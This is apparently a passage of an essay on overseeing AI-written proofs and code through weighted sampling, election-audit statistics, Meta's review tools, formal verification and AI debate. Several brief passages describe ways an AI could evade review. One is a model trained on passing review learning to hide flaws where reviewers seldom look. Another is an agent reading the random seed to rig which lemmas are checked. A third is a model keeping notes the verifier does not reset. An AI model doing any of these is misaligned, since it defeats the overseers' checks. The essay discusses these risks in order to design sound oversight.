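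*Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) created 930 repair tasks from 30 Python projects. In one type of task, an AI model had to rewrite the deleted body of a function from the function's name, inputs and documentation. The model succeeded if all the project's tests passed. The model's failure rate on a function is a rough guide to how often a model would write that function incorrectly.

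They measured a function's position by its *harmonic centrality*:

H(f) = Σ 1/dist(g, f), summed over all functions g that call f directly or through others.

Here dist(g, f) is the smallest number of calls that leads from g to f. A one-standard-deviation increase in centrality cut the odds of success by about 20%, and the same increase in the function's length cut them by about 55%. For a function with an even chance of success, these changes lower the chance to about 44% and 31%, respectively. Central functions are often longer, and adding centrality to a model that already included length barely improved its predictions. The AI models dated from early 2025 or earlier, so today's models would succeed more often, and the size of the effect may have changed.

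In the other type of task, the models had to find a faulty function before repairing it. Neither length nor centrality clearly predicted success. Hariharan and colleagues chose only functions whose removal made at least five tests fail, so the results may not apply to poorly tested code.

Harmonic centrality itself would be an unsafe weight. If 100 end results call one function, and that function is the only caller of a helper, the helper's score is 1 + 100 × ½ = 51, even though an error in the helper could spoil all 100 results.

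### How Meta divides review of AI-written code

Large companies already review some code changes more than others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review. The paper reports that the average developer at Meta submitted 51% more changes per month than a year earlier, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth.

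RADAR excludes some changes, such as those to code covered by financial reporting rules. A machine-learning model then gives each remaining change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident or similar problem. For most changes by human authors, only the safest 5% qualify, but for trusted automated sources the safest 50% can. An AI reviewer then reads the code and rejects anything it classifies as risky. It treats added logging as a sign of safety, which fits the lender example as long as the logging can't crash the program.

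By May 2026 RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720, handling up to 25,000 a day. These changes were later undone at a third of the rate for other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Their median review time was 35% lower than that of human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that human-reviewed changes took more than three times as long.

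The low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR's review works as well as a person's, because RADAR accepts changes that already look safe, and those would cause fewer incidents even without review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. The Diff Risk Score also combines likelihood and harm in one number, so a low score could mean the code is probably right or that an error in it would matter little.

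Spotlight, the ranking tool in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, also comes from Meta. An AI model suggests parts of the code that need attention, a second pass removes weak suggestions, and the tool shows the top few of the rest. It favours correctness, security and performance. Security was the subject of only 2% of comments by Meta's existing AI reviewer, compared with 19.1% of those by human reviewers.

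Spotlight's developers tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. At least one of Spotlight's top five findings pointed to the right place in 9.8% of these changes, compared with 3.0% for the existing AI reviewer. Spotlight found 9.7% of the problems that the human reviewers had found. The test didn't include problems they had missed.

This matters because authors can sometimes release a change without a colleague's approval if Spotlight flags nothing and another tool finds that the change does what the author asked for. Spotlight flagged something in 58% of the problem changes and nothing in the other 42%. The published averages imply that it also flagged nothing in about 62% of the 90 changes without a known problem. If half of all changes had a problem, the absence of a flag would raise the chance that a change is sound from 50% to only about 60%. Meta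 has traced no defects to changes released this way, but programmers undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes.

Neither paper reports a random sample of the changes that skipped human review, so neither can put a bound on the errors among them. RADAR's evaluation relies on operational records and on comparisons over time and between groups, while Spotlight selects the parts that look worst. Meta could get a bound by having people fully check a random sample of RADAR's released changes. However, even if 299 sampled changes had no errors, which is enough to rule out a 1% error rate, there could still be about 3,300 bad changes among the 331,720.

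## What does a weighted sample prove about errors that change the outcome?

A plain random sample can put an upper bound on the share of units that are wrong. To bound the harm from those errors, reviewers draw units in proportion to their criticality weights and use the auditors' arithmetic with weight in place of dollars. They first have to show that an error in a unit can't do more harm than the unit's weight allows.

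### Losses never exceed the faulty weight

An end result is *lost* if errors in its dependencies leave it unsupported. The weight wᵢ of unit i is the total value of the end results that depend on it. Let Q be the set of faulty units and D the total value of the lost results.

Go through the faulty units one at a time and, for each one, write down the value of every end result that depends on it. The values written down for unit i add up to wᵢ. Every lost result depends on at least one faulty unit, so it appears in the list at least once. The list therefore adds up to at least D, which gives the *additive bound*:

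D ≤ Σ wᵢ, summed over the faulty units i in Q.

The inequality still holds if the list repeats a result or includes one that still stands because it has a second proof, since either makes the right-hand side larger. It also holds for programs in which two bugs can cancel out, because a wrong output still requires at least one bug.

The argument assumes that an end result is sound whenever all its dependencies are correct. So every step must belong to some unit, including the last step of a proof, where the author combines the lemmas.

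### The number of draws

Let W be the total weight of all the units and M the materiality threshold. If errors destroy end results worth M or more, the additive bound implies that the faulty units hold at least M/W of the total weight. As with the auditors' false dollars, n independent weighted draws miss all of them with probability at most

(1 − M/W)ⁿ.

This is at most the risk limit α when

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − M/W).

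At a 5% risk limit, n is about 3W/M. The same unit can come up more than once, but the reviewer only has to check it once.

When all end results are worth the same, W is the number of end results multiplied by the average number of units each one depends on. The number of draws needed is then about three times that average, divided by the share of end results that would be unacceptable to lose. The total number of units doesn't matter by itself, so a project made of ten separate copies of a smaller one needs no more draws to rule out losing the same share of its results.

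### The running example at a threshold of 20

Suppose the invented project with 100 end results and 1,000 lemmas would be unacceptable if it lost 20 or more results. The total weight is 2,800, so M/W is 1/140, and (139/140)ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 418. The approximation gives 3 × 28 / 0.2 = 420, where 28 is the average number of lemmas a result depends on.

A lemma's inclusion probability is 1 − (1 − wᵢ/W)ⁿ.

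| Layer | Lemmas | Weight of each | Inclusion probability | Expected number checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 10 | 100 | about 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 0.78 | 70 |
| Outer | 900 | 1 | 0.14 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 205 |

The 418 draws lead to only about 205 different lemmas, mainly because about 149 of them land on the ten core lemmas.

A plain random sample would have to be much larger. One faulty core lemma is enough to invalidate all 100 results, and a plain sample must cover 950 of the 1,000 lemmas to have a 95% chance of including that lemma. A plain sample of 205 lemmas would have a 20.5% chance of including it.

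The weighted sample does worst when the errors are in lightly used lemmas. If 20 outer lemmas are wrong and each supports a different result, the project loses exactly 20 results, and the sample misses all the errors 4.99% of the time, just under the 5% limit.

### Drawing precincts by the error they could hide

Election auditors use the same calculation. After an election, officials can recount the paper ballots in some precincts (voting districts that each report their own totals) and compare the counts with the electronic ones. Large precincts have room for more error than small ones. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest give each precinct an error bound, the most that error or fraud there could have added to the winner's lead, and draw precincts with probability proportional to that bound. Their formula for the number of draws is the one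 above, with the error bound as the criticality weight and the reported lead as M.

The additive step also has a counterpart in election audits. Stark (2008), in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, proved that the reported winner really won if the errors in the winner's favour, summed over all precincts, total less than the lead. The sum can overstate the damage because errors in different precincts may cancel out or, in a proof, because several errors may invalidate the same results.

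Aslam and colleagues tested the method on the precinct sizes from a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, which had 640 precincts of 132 to 1,637 votes each. They assumed a lead of 1%, a risk limit of 8%, and a cheat who would switch at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct to avoid being noticed. Fraud in the seven largest precincts could then change the result, so a plain random sample would need 193 precincts, with about 95,000 ballots to recount. Sampling by error bound would need about 92 different precincts and 50,000 ballots. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) reports that several of California's pilot audits, including one in Orange County, used this kind of sampling.

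The saving is larger in the running example, where core lemmas weigh 100 times as much as outer ones, than in Ohio, where the largest precinct is only about 12 times the size of the smallest.

### Deciding unit by unit

Aslam and colleagues also describe a variant in which the auditor decides separately for each unit whether to check it, for example by rolling dice. A unit of weight w is checked with probability

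1 − α^(w/M).

To see where this comes from, let q(w) be the chance of skipping a unit of weight w. Aslam and colleagues wanted the chance of missing a set of faulty units to depend only on the set's total weight. A cheat would then gain nothing by choosing between one large unit and several small ones. Since the auditor decides on each unit independently, the chance of skipping two units is the product of their separate chances. The requirement is therefore

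q(a + b) = q(a) × q(b).

The exponential function q(w) = e^(−w/c), for some constant c, satisfies it. If the faulty units have a total weight of T, the auditor skips all of them with probability e^(−T/c), which is at most e^(−M/c) whenever T is at least M. Setting e^(−M/c) equal to α gives c = M / ln(1/α), so q(w) = α^(w/M).

In the running example, a middle lemma has a weight of 10, half of M. The auditor skips it with probability √0.05, or 22.4%, and skips both of any given two middle lemmas with probability 5%. The auditor checks an outer lemma with probability 13.9% and skips a core lemma with probability 0.05⁵, about one in three million. The expected number of checks is again about 205, and the actual number usually falls between about 183 and 227.

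Drawing with replacement is slightly more efficient, while the unit-by-unit rule adapts more easily to changes. Suppose that the authors add two theorems after the auditor has chosen the sample, and that both use a particular middle lemma. Its weight rises from 10 to 12, so its required probability rises from p = 77.6% to p′ = 83.4%. If the auditor skipped the lemma the first time, Aslam and colleagues' rule is to check it now with probability (p′ − p)/(1 − p), which is 25.9%. The rule gives the same probability to a separate unit of weight 2, so the auditor only has to make a random draw for the added weight. The rule also helps when several groups of readers rely on the same work and have different thresholds, because the auditor can calculate a probability for each group and use the highest.

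In an earlier draft of *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Rivest (2007) reduced every size above the threshold to the threshold, since a unit that can change the outcome by itself is no more dangerous if it is larger. In the running example, this lowers the weight of each core lemma from 100 to 20. The bound still holds, because any set of units that weighed at least 20 before the change still does. The total weight falls to 2,000 and the number of draws to 299.

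The expected number of different lemmas checked stays at about 204, because the 119 draws saved are mostly repeat draws of core lemmas. However, the chance of checking a given core lemma falls from almost 100% to 95%. Reviewers should therefore keep the full weights or check every core lemma, just as auditors check every entry larger than the sampling interval.

### Why related errors don't weaken the guarantee

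Errors in a long proof are rarely independent. An AI model may misapply a definition in the same way in 50 lemmas, and a tired author may make most of the errors in the last chapter. The usual form of Birnbaum importance assumes that parts fail independently, but the sampling guarantee does not.

For any fixed set of faulty units, the derivation calculates the chance that the draws miss it, without using a probability that a lemma is wrong. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) set up their audits the same way in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They treat the items and their true labels as fixed, so the only probability comes from the random choice of which items to inspect.

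The guarantee therefore holds even against an author who knows every weight and the sampling rule, and places errors where reviewers are least likely to look. Aslam and colleagues likewise assume a cheater who knows each precinct's chance of selection but can't predict which precincts will be drawn.

This protection holds only if the reviewers fix the work, the weights and the number of draws before they draw the sample, and the author cannot predict or influence the random numbers. An AI agent that can read the random seed before it finishes a proof could, in principle, make sure the selected lemmas are sound. Aslam and colleagues suggest publishing the table of probabilities and a video of the dice rolls. For a proof or codebase, the reviewers could publish a cryptographic hash of the finished files before generating the seed.

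Relations between errors affect how likely the work is to be bad before any sampling, so they matter to a reader who wants to combine the sample with a prior belief.

### Overlapping damage makes the bound cautious

When several errors invalidate the same results, the total weight of the faulty lemmas is larger than the number of results lost, so the sample is more likely to catch at least one error than the formula guarantees. Suppose that each of the 100 results uses nine outer lemmas. If all nine are wrong for each of 20 results, the project loses 20 results, but the faulty lemmas have a total weight of 180. The chance that all 418 draws miss them is less than one in a hundred billion.

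This justifies making fewer draws only if the reviewer can rule out the case in which 20 errors each invalidate a different result. Otherwise, even a cleverer method can't reduce the work much.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a limit of this kind for items of equal weight. In their setting, a search has excluded N₀ documents, and an auditor wants to show that it missed fewer than m relevant ones. The auditor may choose each document after seeing the previous results. Suppose that the method wrongly certifies a bad search with probability at most δ, and fails to certify a perfect one with probability at most β. It must then inspect, on average, at least

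(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

excluded documents when the search is perfect.

In the proof, the method is run on a perfect search, and then m random excluded documents are made relevant. If the method inspects only a few documents, it will probably miss all the changed ones, so it will get the same labels and issue the same certificate, which is now false. A plain random sample needs at most about ln(1/δ) × N₀/m inspections, which at δ = 5% is within a factor of about 3.2 of the minimum.

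The same argument works for the 900 outer lemmas, if each result uses nine of them and the 20 errors each affect a different result. Any method that always passes a perfect project and passes one with 20 such errors at most 5% of the time has to check at least 43 outer lemmas on average. The weighted sample checks 125, so a better method could save at most 82 of these checks on average.

### A weight that is too low breaks the guarantee

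The additive bound requires each item's weight to be at least the value of the end results that an error in that item could destroy. Suppose the person building the dependency graph misses most of the links to one core lemma and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 100. The total weight falls to 2,701, and the formula gives a sample size of 404 draws. If that lemma is wrong, all 100 results are lost, yet the sample misses the error 86% of the time, while the reviewers believe the risk is 5%.

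If reviewers are confident that no weight is too low by more than a factor of c, they can restore the guarantee by replacing M with M/c. For c = 2, the threshold in the running example becomes 10. The number of draws doubles to 838, but the expected number of different lemmas rises only from 205 to about 328. This margin doesn't help with a weight of zero, because twice zero is still zero. A small minimum weight gives every unit some chance of selection, but the 5% limit still fails for a unit whose real weight is much larger than the minimum.

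A missing link is the most likely cause of a weight that is far too low. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of the shared-data problem that arises in program verification, in which software proves that code meets a written specification. A proof about one function often relies on a property of shared data, such as that a list of payments is in date order. That property holds only if every function that changes the data preserves it.

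Brugger and colleagues note that earlier tools for tracing what a proof depends on can miss indirect dependencies. Their tool records which facts the automated prover used in each proof, then joins these records across functions. They illustrate it with a short function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n and is specified to return n(n + 1)/2. One line of the code is an assumption that the counter, which starts at 0, is no larger than n. The verifier uses this assumption to prove a fact about the loop, then uses that fact to prove the formula, so the formula depends on the assumption only indirectly.

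The assumption is false for negative n. If n is −2, the function returns 0 but the formula gives 1, so the function is wrong even though the verifier accepts it. A reviewer who counted only the formula's direct dependencies would give the assumption a weight of zero. The code also states that n must be at most 1,000, but the proof never uses this requirement, so it can safely have a weight of zero.

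The additive bound requires a sound dependency graph, meaning one with no missing links. Extra links only raise W, and therefore the number of draws. Brugger and colleagues report that their graphs were sound, and precise enough to be useful, on benchmarks that included a verified internet router. Their tool also treats anything the verifier hasn't proved yet as an assumption, so unfinished parts of a project get weights.

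Weights can also be too low because they are based on values that are too low. In the Ohio example, the error bounds rest on the assumption that nobody would switch more than a fifth of a precinct's votes. Stark calls assumptions of this kind hard to justify, and prefers bounds that follow from records, such as the number of ballots sent to the precinct. A count of dependent theorems has a similar advantage, because an error can't invalidate more theorems than exist. But the $1,000,000 that a reviewer assigns to errors in the lender's payouts is an estimate, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

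### What happens when authors split units

Dividing a ledger entry into ten smaller ones doesn't change the total number of dollars, but dividing a core lemma into ten pieces can multiply its total weight by ten. If all 100 results need every piece, each piece has a weight of 100, because an error in any piece would still invalidate all of the results.

If the authors do this to all ten core lemmas, the total weight rises from 2,800 to 11,800 and the required draws rise from 418 to 1,766. The sample then contains about 295 different units. The extra 90 units are pieces of the ten core lemmas, which the reviewers would have read anyway.

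Suppose instead that each middle lemma is divided into ten pieces, each supporting one of the ten results that depended on the whole lemma. Each piece has a weight of 1, so the total weight stays at 2,800. The table assumes that the pieces of a lemma are equally long.

| Division | Total weight | Draws | Expected units checked | Reading, in whole lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lemmas | 2,800 | 418 | 205 | 205 |
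| Core lemmas in ten pieces, all needed by every result | 11,800 | 1,766 | 295 | 205 |
| Middle lemmas in ten pieces, each needed by one result | 2,800 | 418 | 260 | 147 |

In the last row, reviewers get the same guarantee from reading the equivalent of 12 or 13 middle lemmas instead of 70. Splitting is therefore useful when it separates parts that different results rely on. Aslam and colleagues recommend dividing the ballots of large precincts into smaller batches where possible, which helps in the same way, since each batch can contain only part of the precinct's error.

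The example also shows that the number of draws is a poor measure of effort. Reviewers can estimate their workload by multiplying each unit's inclusion probability by the time it takes to check, then adding up the results for all units.

### A clean sample and the average error rate

After 418 clean draws, a reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that the faulty lemmas hold less than 1/140 of the total weight, and therefore that the project has lost fewer than 20 results. Because every lemma in this project has a weight of at least 1, fewer than 20 lemmas can be faulty. The average error rate could still be as high as 1.9%.

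An unweighted sample of 205 lemmas that found no errors would give a tighter limit on the error rate. It would rule out 13 or more faulty lemmas at the same confidence, so the rate could be at most 1.2%. But up to 12 faulty lemmas could remain, and if one were a core lemma, the project could have lost everything.

The weighted sample can put an upper bound on the number of errors in this example only because no lemma has a very small weight. It could not bound the number of errors among abandoned lemmas, which have zero weight.

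When a weighted sample contains errors, the share of checked lemmas that are wrong is not an estimate of the average error rate, because core lemmas make up 1% of the project but about 5% of the checked lemmas. To estimate the total number of errors, a reviewer has to count each error found as 1 divided by that lemma's inclusion probability. One faulty outer lemma counts as about seven errors, because the sample includes only 14% of the outer lemmas.

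The 5% risk limit is the chance that unacceptable work would pass. The chance that work that has passed is unacceptable also depends on how likely the work was to be acceptable before sampling. Under the Bayes' rule that Bańka and Chudziak use, a reader who gave the project a 50% chance of being acceptable should raise that to at least 95% after a clean sample, and a reader who began at 10% should raise it to at least 69%. These figures assume that acceptable work always passes, which is true only if it has no errors.

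Work with only a few harmless errors often fails the check. If five outer lemmas are wrong, the project loses at most five results, well below the threshold, but the 418 draws still include at least one of the errors 53% of the time. Reviewers therefore need a plan for what to do when a check fails.

### After the sample finds an error

Stark criticised earlier proposals for election audits because they covered how to calculate the number of precincts to recount, but not what to do if the recount found a discrepancy. Recounts routinely find small discrepancies. He argued that a complete procedure has to end either by confirming the result or with a full count.

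Correcting the errors found in the sample isn't enough to justify accepting the work. Suppose that 40 outer lemmas are wrong and each supports a different result. The 418 draws find five or six of them on average. If the authors repair only those and the reviewers then accept the project, about 34 results are still lost despite the guarantee.

When a sample reveals errors, the work's authors should repair them, and the reviewers should recompute the weights and draw a fresh sample from the whole revised work. A repair can change a lemma's statement, add new lemmas or remove a dependency, so the old weights may be wrong. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that the old sample can't certify the revised work because its findings shaped the revisions, so it no longer behaves like a random sample of that work. The findings can still guide repairs. If one lemma misuses a definition, the work's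 authors should look for the same mistake wherever the definition appears, including in unsampled lemmas.

If a new sample includes a lemma that reviewers have already found correct, they can reuse the earlier verdict as long as neither the lemma nor any definition it uses has changed.

Each new sample gives unacceptable work another chance to pass. Two rounds, each at a 5% risk limit, could pass it up to 10% of the time. Stark divides the risk limit among the rounds in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous round's share in each later one. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many rounds there are.

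In the running example, the first round then needs 515 draws instead of 418, which increases the expected number of different lemmas from 205 to about 237. If the repairs leave the weights unchanged, the second round needs 612 draws, which select about 267 lemmas, about 160 of which the reviewers haven't seen before. Each further round needs about 97 more draws than the one before. Reviewers have to choose this schedule before the first draw, because a first round that uses the full 5% risk leaves none for a second.

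Alternatively, the reviewers can decide in advance to tolerate one faulty draw without a repair. The auditors' limit then rises from 3.00 to 4.75, which means about 665 draws. This suits work that is hard to change, such as a published paper. Repeated rounds are a better fit when a proof or program's authors are still willing to correct it.

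## What can sampling promise when a single error is fatal?

In the second version of the running example, one final theorem depends on all 1,000 lemmas, so every lemma has a weight of 1, and the materiality threshold is 1. At a 5% risk limit, the weighted-sampling formula gives 2,995 draws, which cover about 950 different lemmas. Sampling therefore saves reviewers only about a twentieth of the work, and no other way of choosing lemmas can save more.

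### The least-checked lemma sets the limit

For any rule for choosing lemmas, let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of lemma i. Suppose that only lemma j is wrong and that the checker never errs. The review catches the error exactly when it includes lemma j, which happens with probability πⱼ. If the error could be in any lemma, the reviewers can guarantee only that they will catch it with probability at least the smallest πᵢ.

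If several lemmas are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is no lower than the highest inclusion probability among them. The worst case is therefore a single error in the lemma that reviewers are least likely to check.

The inclusion probabilities of the 1,000 lemmas add up to k, the expected number of lemmas checked. The smallest probability can't exceed the average, k/1,000, and equals it only if all the probabilities are the same. Checking every lemma with equal probability therefore gives the best guarantee of catching a single error wherever it is, and a 95% guarantee requires k = 950.

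Reviewers can't improve the guarantee by choosing each lemma after seeing the previous verdicts. Every verdict is "correct" until they find the error, so until then they make the same choices as they would for a perfect proof. Favouring short lemmas doesn't help either. If lemma i takes cᵢ hours to check and reviewers check it with probability πᵢ, the expected time is the sum of πᵢcᵢ, which is at least the smallest πᵢ times the time for a full review. A 95% guarantee requires every πᵢ to be at least 95%, so it takes at least 95% of the full review time on average, however the author divides the proof into lemmas.

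### What weighting costs

Suppose the reviewers weight each lemma by how many of the 100 results it supports, as in the first version of the example. Their 418 draws select about 205 different lemmas. The table compares this sample with 205 lemmas chosen with equal probability.

| Where the one error is | Chance of catching it, weighted | Chance of catching it, equal |
|---|---|---|
| A core lemma | about 100% | 20.5% |
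| A middle lemma | 78% | 20.5% |
| An outer lemma | 14% | 20.5% |
| Equally likely to be in any lemma | 20.5% | 20.5% |

The last row is the same in both columns because it depends only on the average inclusion probability. Weighting helps if errors are more common in core lemmas and hurts if they are more common in outer ones. To reach 95% for outer lemmas with these weights, the reviewers would need 8,387 draws, which select about 955 distinct lemmas.

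A clean result from either sample of 205 is weak evidence that the proof is correct. If a reader thinks the proof has a 50% chance of containing one error, and otherwise contains none, then by the Bayes' rule that Bańka and Chudziak apply to clean samples, the reader's confidence that the proof is correct should rise only from 50% to 56% after an equal sample finds nothing.

Assuming that the outer lemmas contain no errors is risky when the author knows the weights, as anyone with the proof and its dependency graph can. An author with one doubtful step can move it from a core lemma to an outer one and raise the chance of passing from almost zero to 86%. This can also happen without intent. If developers train an AI system by rewarding it whenever its proofs pass review, the training favours proofs whose flaws lie where reviewers seldom look. Equal checking removes the incentive, because an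 error has the same 79.5% chance of escaping wherever it is.

### The same limit for other arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that covers arguments of any form, including those that don't need all their parts. A set of claims is *fatal* if the conclusion changes when exactly those claims are wrong. Suppose each claim has a number tᵢ ≥ 0, chosen so that the numbers in every fatal set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of these numbers over all claims is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ.

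If a reviewer draws claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting any given fatal set. Li and colleagues prove that no other probabilities give a better guarantee, because under any choice some fatal set has a total probability of at most 1/ρ.

In the single-theorem example, each lemma is a fatal set by itself, so every tᵢ must be at least 1 and ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that an author concludes that most of 90 published studies support a treatment, and counts 60 that do. At least 15 of those 60 must be wrong before the majority disappears, so each can have a t of 1/15, and ρ is 4. Eleven random draws from the 60 then catch a false conclusion more than 95% of the time. But if the author claims support from 50 studies out of 99, a single mistake destroys the majority. ρ is then 50, and the reviewer has to check 48 of the 50 to have at least a 95% chance of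 catching a false conclusion.

By the additive bound, the criticality weights from the previous section, divided by M, are one valid choice of t. The best choice needs at most as many draws, but finding it requires knowing every fatal set, and a large project may have too many to list.

The lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* implies that a reviewer must still check at least 900 of the 1,000 lemmas to be right 95% of the time, on sound and flawed proofs alike, even if they can question the author at any length. The bound assumes that the only way to learn whether a lemma is correct is to ask for a verdict on it, as with human judgement. Reviewers can avoid it by replacing judgement with computation or by asking for a different argument.

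### Let software check every step

If the author writes the whole proof in Lean, people need to read only the final statement and its definitions instead of sampling the 1,000 lemmas. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this way of overseeing long arguments written by AI. For a program, the specification plays the role of the theorem. Miranda notes that AWS uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access-control rules.

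The limit on sampling still applies to whatever people have to read. One wrong definition in the final statement can be as damaging as a false lemma, so reviewers should read every declaration that a tool such as Lean Compass leaves for them. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof, presumably because people will trust it.

This approach needs a complete translation. If 40 of the 1,000 lemmas exist only on paper, a 95% guarantee requires checking 38 of them. Published results that the proof cites must also have formal versions, unless the reviewers trust them.

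People disagree about how much can be expressed mathematically. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could be in principle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from tasks where that seems out of reach for now, such as judging whether every passage of a long legal contract is acceptable. The reviewer has to consult a person or an outside database for such tasks, and software can't check the answer by following rules.

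### Spread each error across the whole proof

An author can also rewrite a formal proof so that a single error affects much of the text. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols has a fixed chance of catching any error, no matter how long the proof is. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that every formal proof can be rewritten in this form, with a new length that is at most a fixed power of the old one.

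For example, each step of a three-step proof can have an error bit, which is 0 if the step is right and 1 if it is wrong. For every group of steps, we can record whether the group contains an odd number of errors. The table shows the results for a proof in which only step 2 is wrong.

| Group of steps | Entry |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
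| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

Half of the entries are 1, although only one step is wrong. The same is true of any proof with at least one error. For any wrong step, we can pair each group that leaves it out with the same group plus that step. Adding the step changes the number of errors by one, so exactly one entry in each pair is 1. A checker who reads five random entries misses the error with probability 1/32, or about 3%, whether the proof has three steps or 1,000.

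A dishonest author could write 0 in every row. To prevent this, the checker must derive the entries from the proof itself. Suppose the proof consists of 0s and 1s, and a step claims that c is 1 exactly when a and b differ. The step's error bit is the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 2. The entry for a group of steps is then the remainder when the sum of certain symbols in the proof is divided by 2.

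The author writes down the remainder for every possible set of symbols and fixes this list before learning what the checker will read. The checker picks a random group of steps, works out which set of symbols corresponds to it, and reads the remainder for that set. It also makes random comparisons to check that the remainders all come from the same proof. For instance, the remainders for two separate sets must add up to the remainder for the two sets together. Steps that multiply symbols need a second list, for products of symbols.

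A list of this kind for n symbols has 2ⁿ remainders, so it is too large to use for a long proof. Practical schemes use polynomials instead, which spread errors in a similar way but need far less space.

The method needs a formula that computes each step's error bit from its symbols. Nobody has such a formula for whether an informal argument would convince an expert, or whether a contract clause is fair. Someone would have to judge all 500 informal lemmas in a group to find the group's entry. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, explain that this is why several classic results about checking long computations don't carry over to computations that consult human judgement. Li and colleagues add that using the classic methods would essentially require reading the "code" behind the judgement.

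Guan and colleagues check a calculation by encoding it and spot-checking the outside answers it uses. In their experiment, a long calculation repeatedly calls an image classifier to identify the digit in a picture. The prover, the program whose work is under review, records the classifier's claimed answers and encodes the calculation that uses them. The verifier reads a few places in the encoding, then calls the classifier to check a random sample of the answers. For calculations with 256 to about 67 million classifier calls, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion.

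Such a small number of calls is enough only because these calculations give the same result when a small share of the classifier's answers are wrong. The encoding guards against errors in the calculation, but wrong answers from outside the calculation are easy to catch only if they are common.

The prover's answer to each question also must not depend on the earlier questions. When the prover is an AI model, the verifier can restore it to a saved state before each question, so it doesn't remember the earlier ones. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

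Probabilistically checkable proofs offer human reviewers little beyond what Lean does, because an ordinary computer can usually check every line of a formal proof. Rewriting a proof in probabilistically checkable form matters more when the checking computer is much weaker than the one that did the work.

### Ask for an argument that survives small errors

When judgement can't be replaced, the author can look for an argument that doesn't depend on every claim. Chen and colleagues call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small share of the outside answers change. If a conclusion based on 1,000 claims still holds when any 100 of them are wrong, 29 random checks are enough to catch a false conclusion with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake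 can overturn has little value.

Giving every lemma a second proof isn't enough to turn a proof into such an argument. Suppose each of the 1,000 lemmas has two separate proofs. The theorem now survives any single error, but it fails if both proofs of the same lemma are wrong. These 1,000 pairs don't overlap, so however the draws are weighted, at least one pair has no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit on any draw, and ρ is still 1,000. The second proofs make a fatal failure less likely if the errors in a lemma's two proofs are independent, but they don't make it easier to find.

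### Errors that nobody can find

An opponent might also point out the error. In *AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends a conclusion and another attacks it. The defender splits its argument into smaller claims, the attacker picks the one that looks wrong, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If the attacker can always find the flaw, the judge needs to check only one claim.

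In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that they often fail. A dishonest debater can build an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is wrong although neither knows where the error is.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller prime factors, and splits this into the claims that there are none below some number X and none above it. A standard test quickly shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so the honest debater knows one of the claims is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to find where the factors lie, which is far harder.

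An honest argument can look almost the same. Its author defends a long chain of true claims while a dishonest critic insists that one of them must be wrong but can't say which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument whose individual steps nearly always pass inspection. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different, but they built convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

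A debater can choose supporting claims that would each probably be true if the answer were right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. Among many such claims, some are probably false, so the debater can support almost any answer without knowing which claims are false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only an argument short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or one that fails only if it has many flaws. Random sampling works in the same two cases.

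### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal with obfuscation by no longer asking the opponent to find the flaw. A *prover* defends an answer, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover splits its current claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims.
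3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low. This becomes the current claim.
4. After several rounds, a person judges the last claim.

In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities disagree with the old probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they disagree in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The points at stake grow each round.

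Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. An obfuscated argument no longer helps the prover, who must know where the flaw is to benefit from it.

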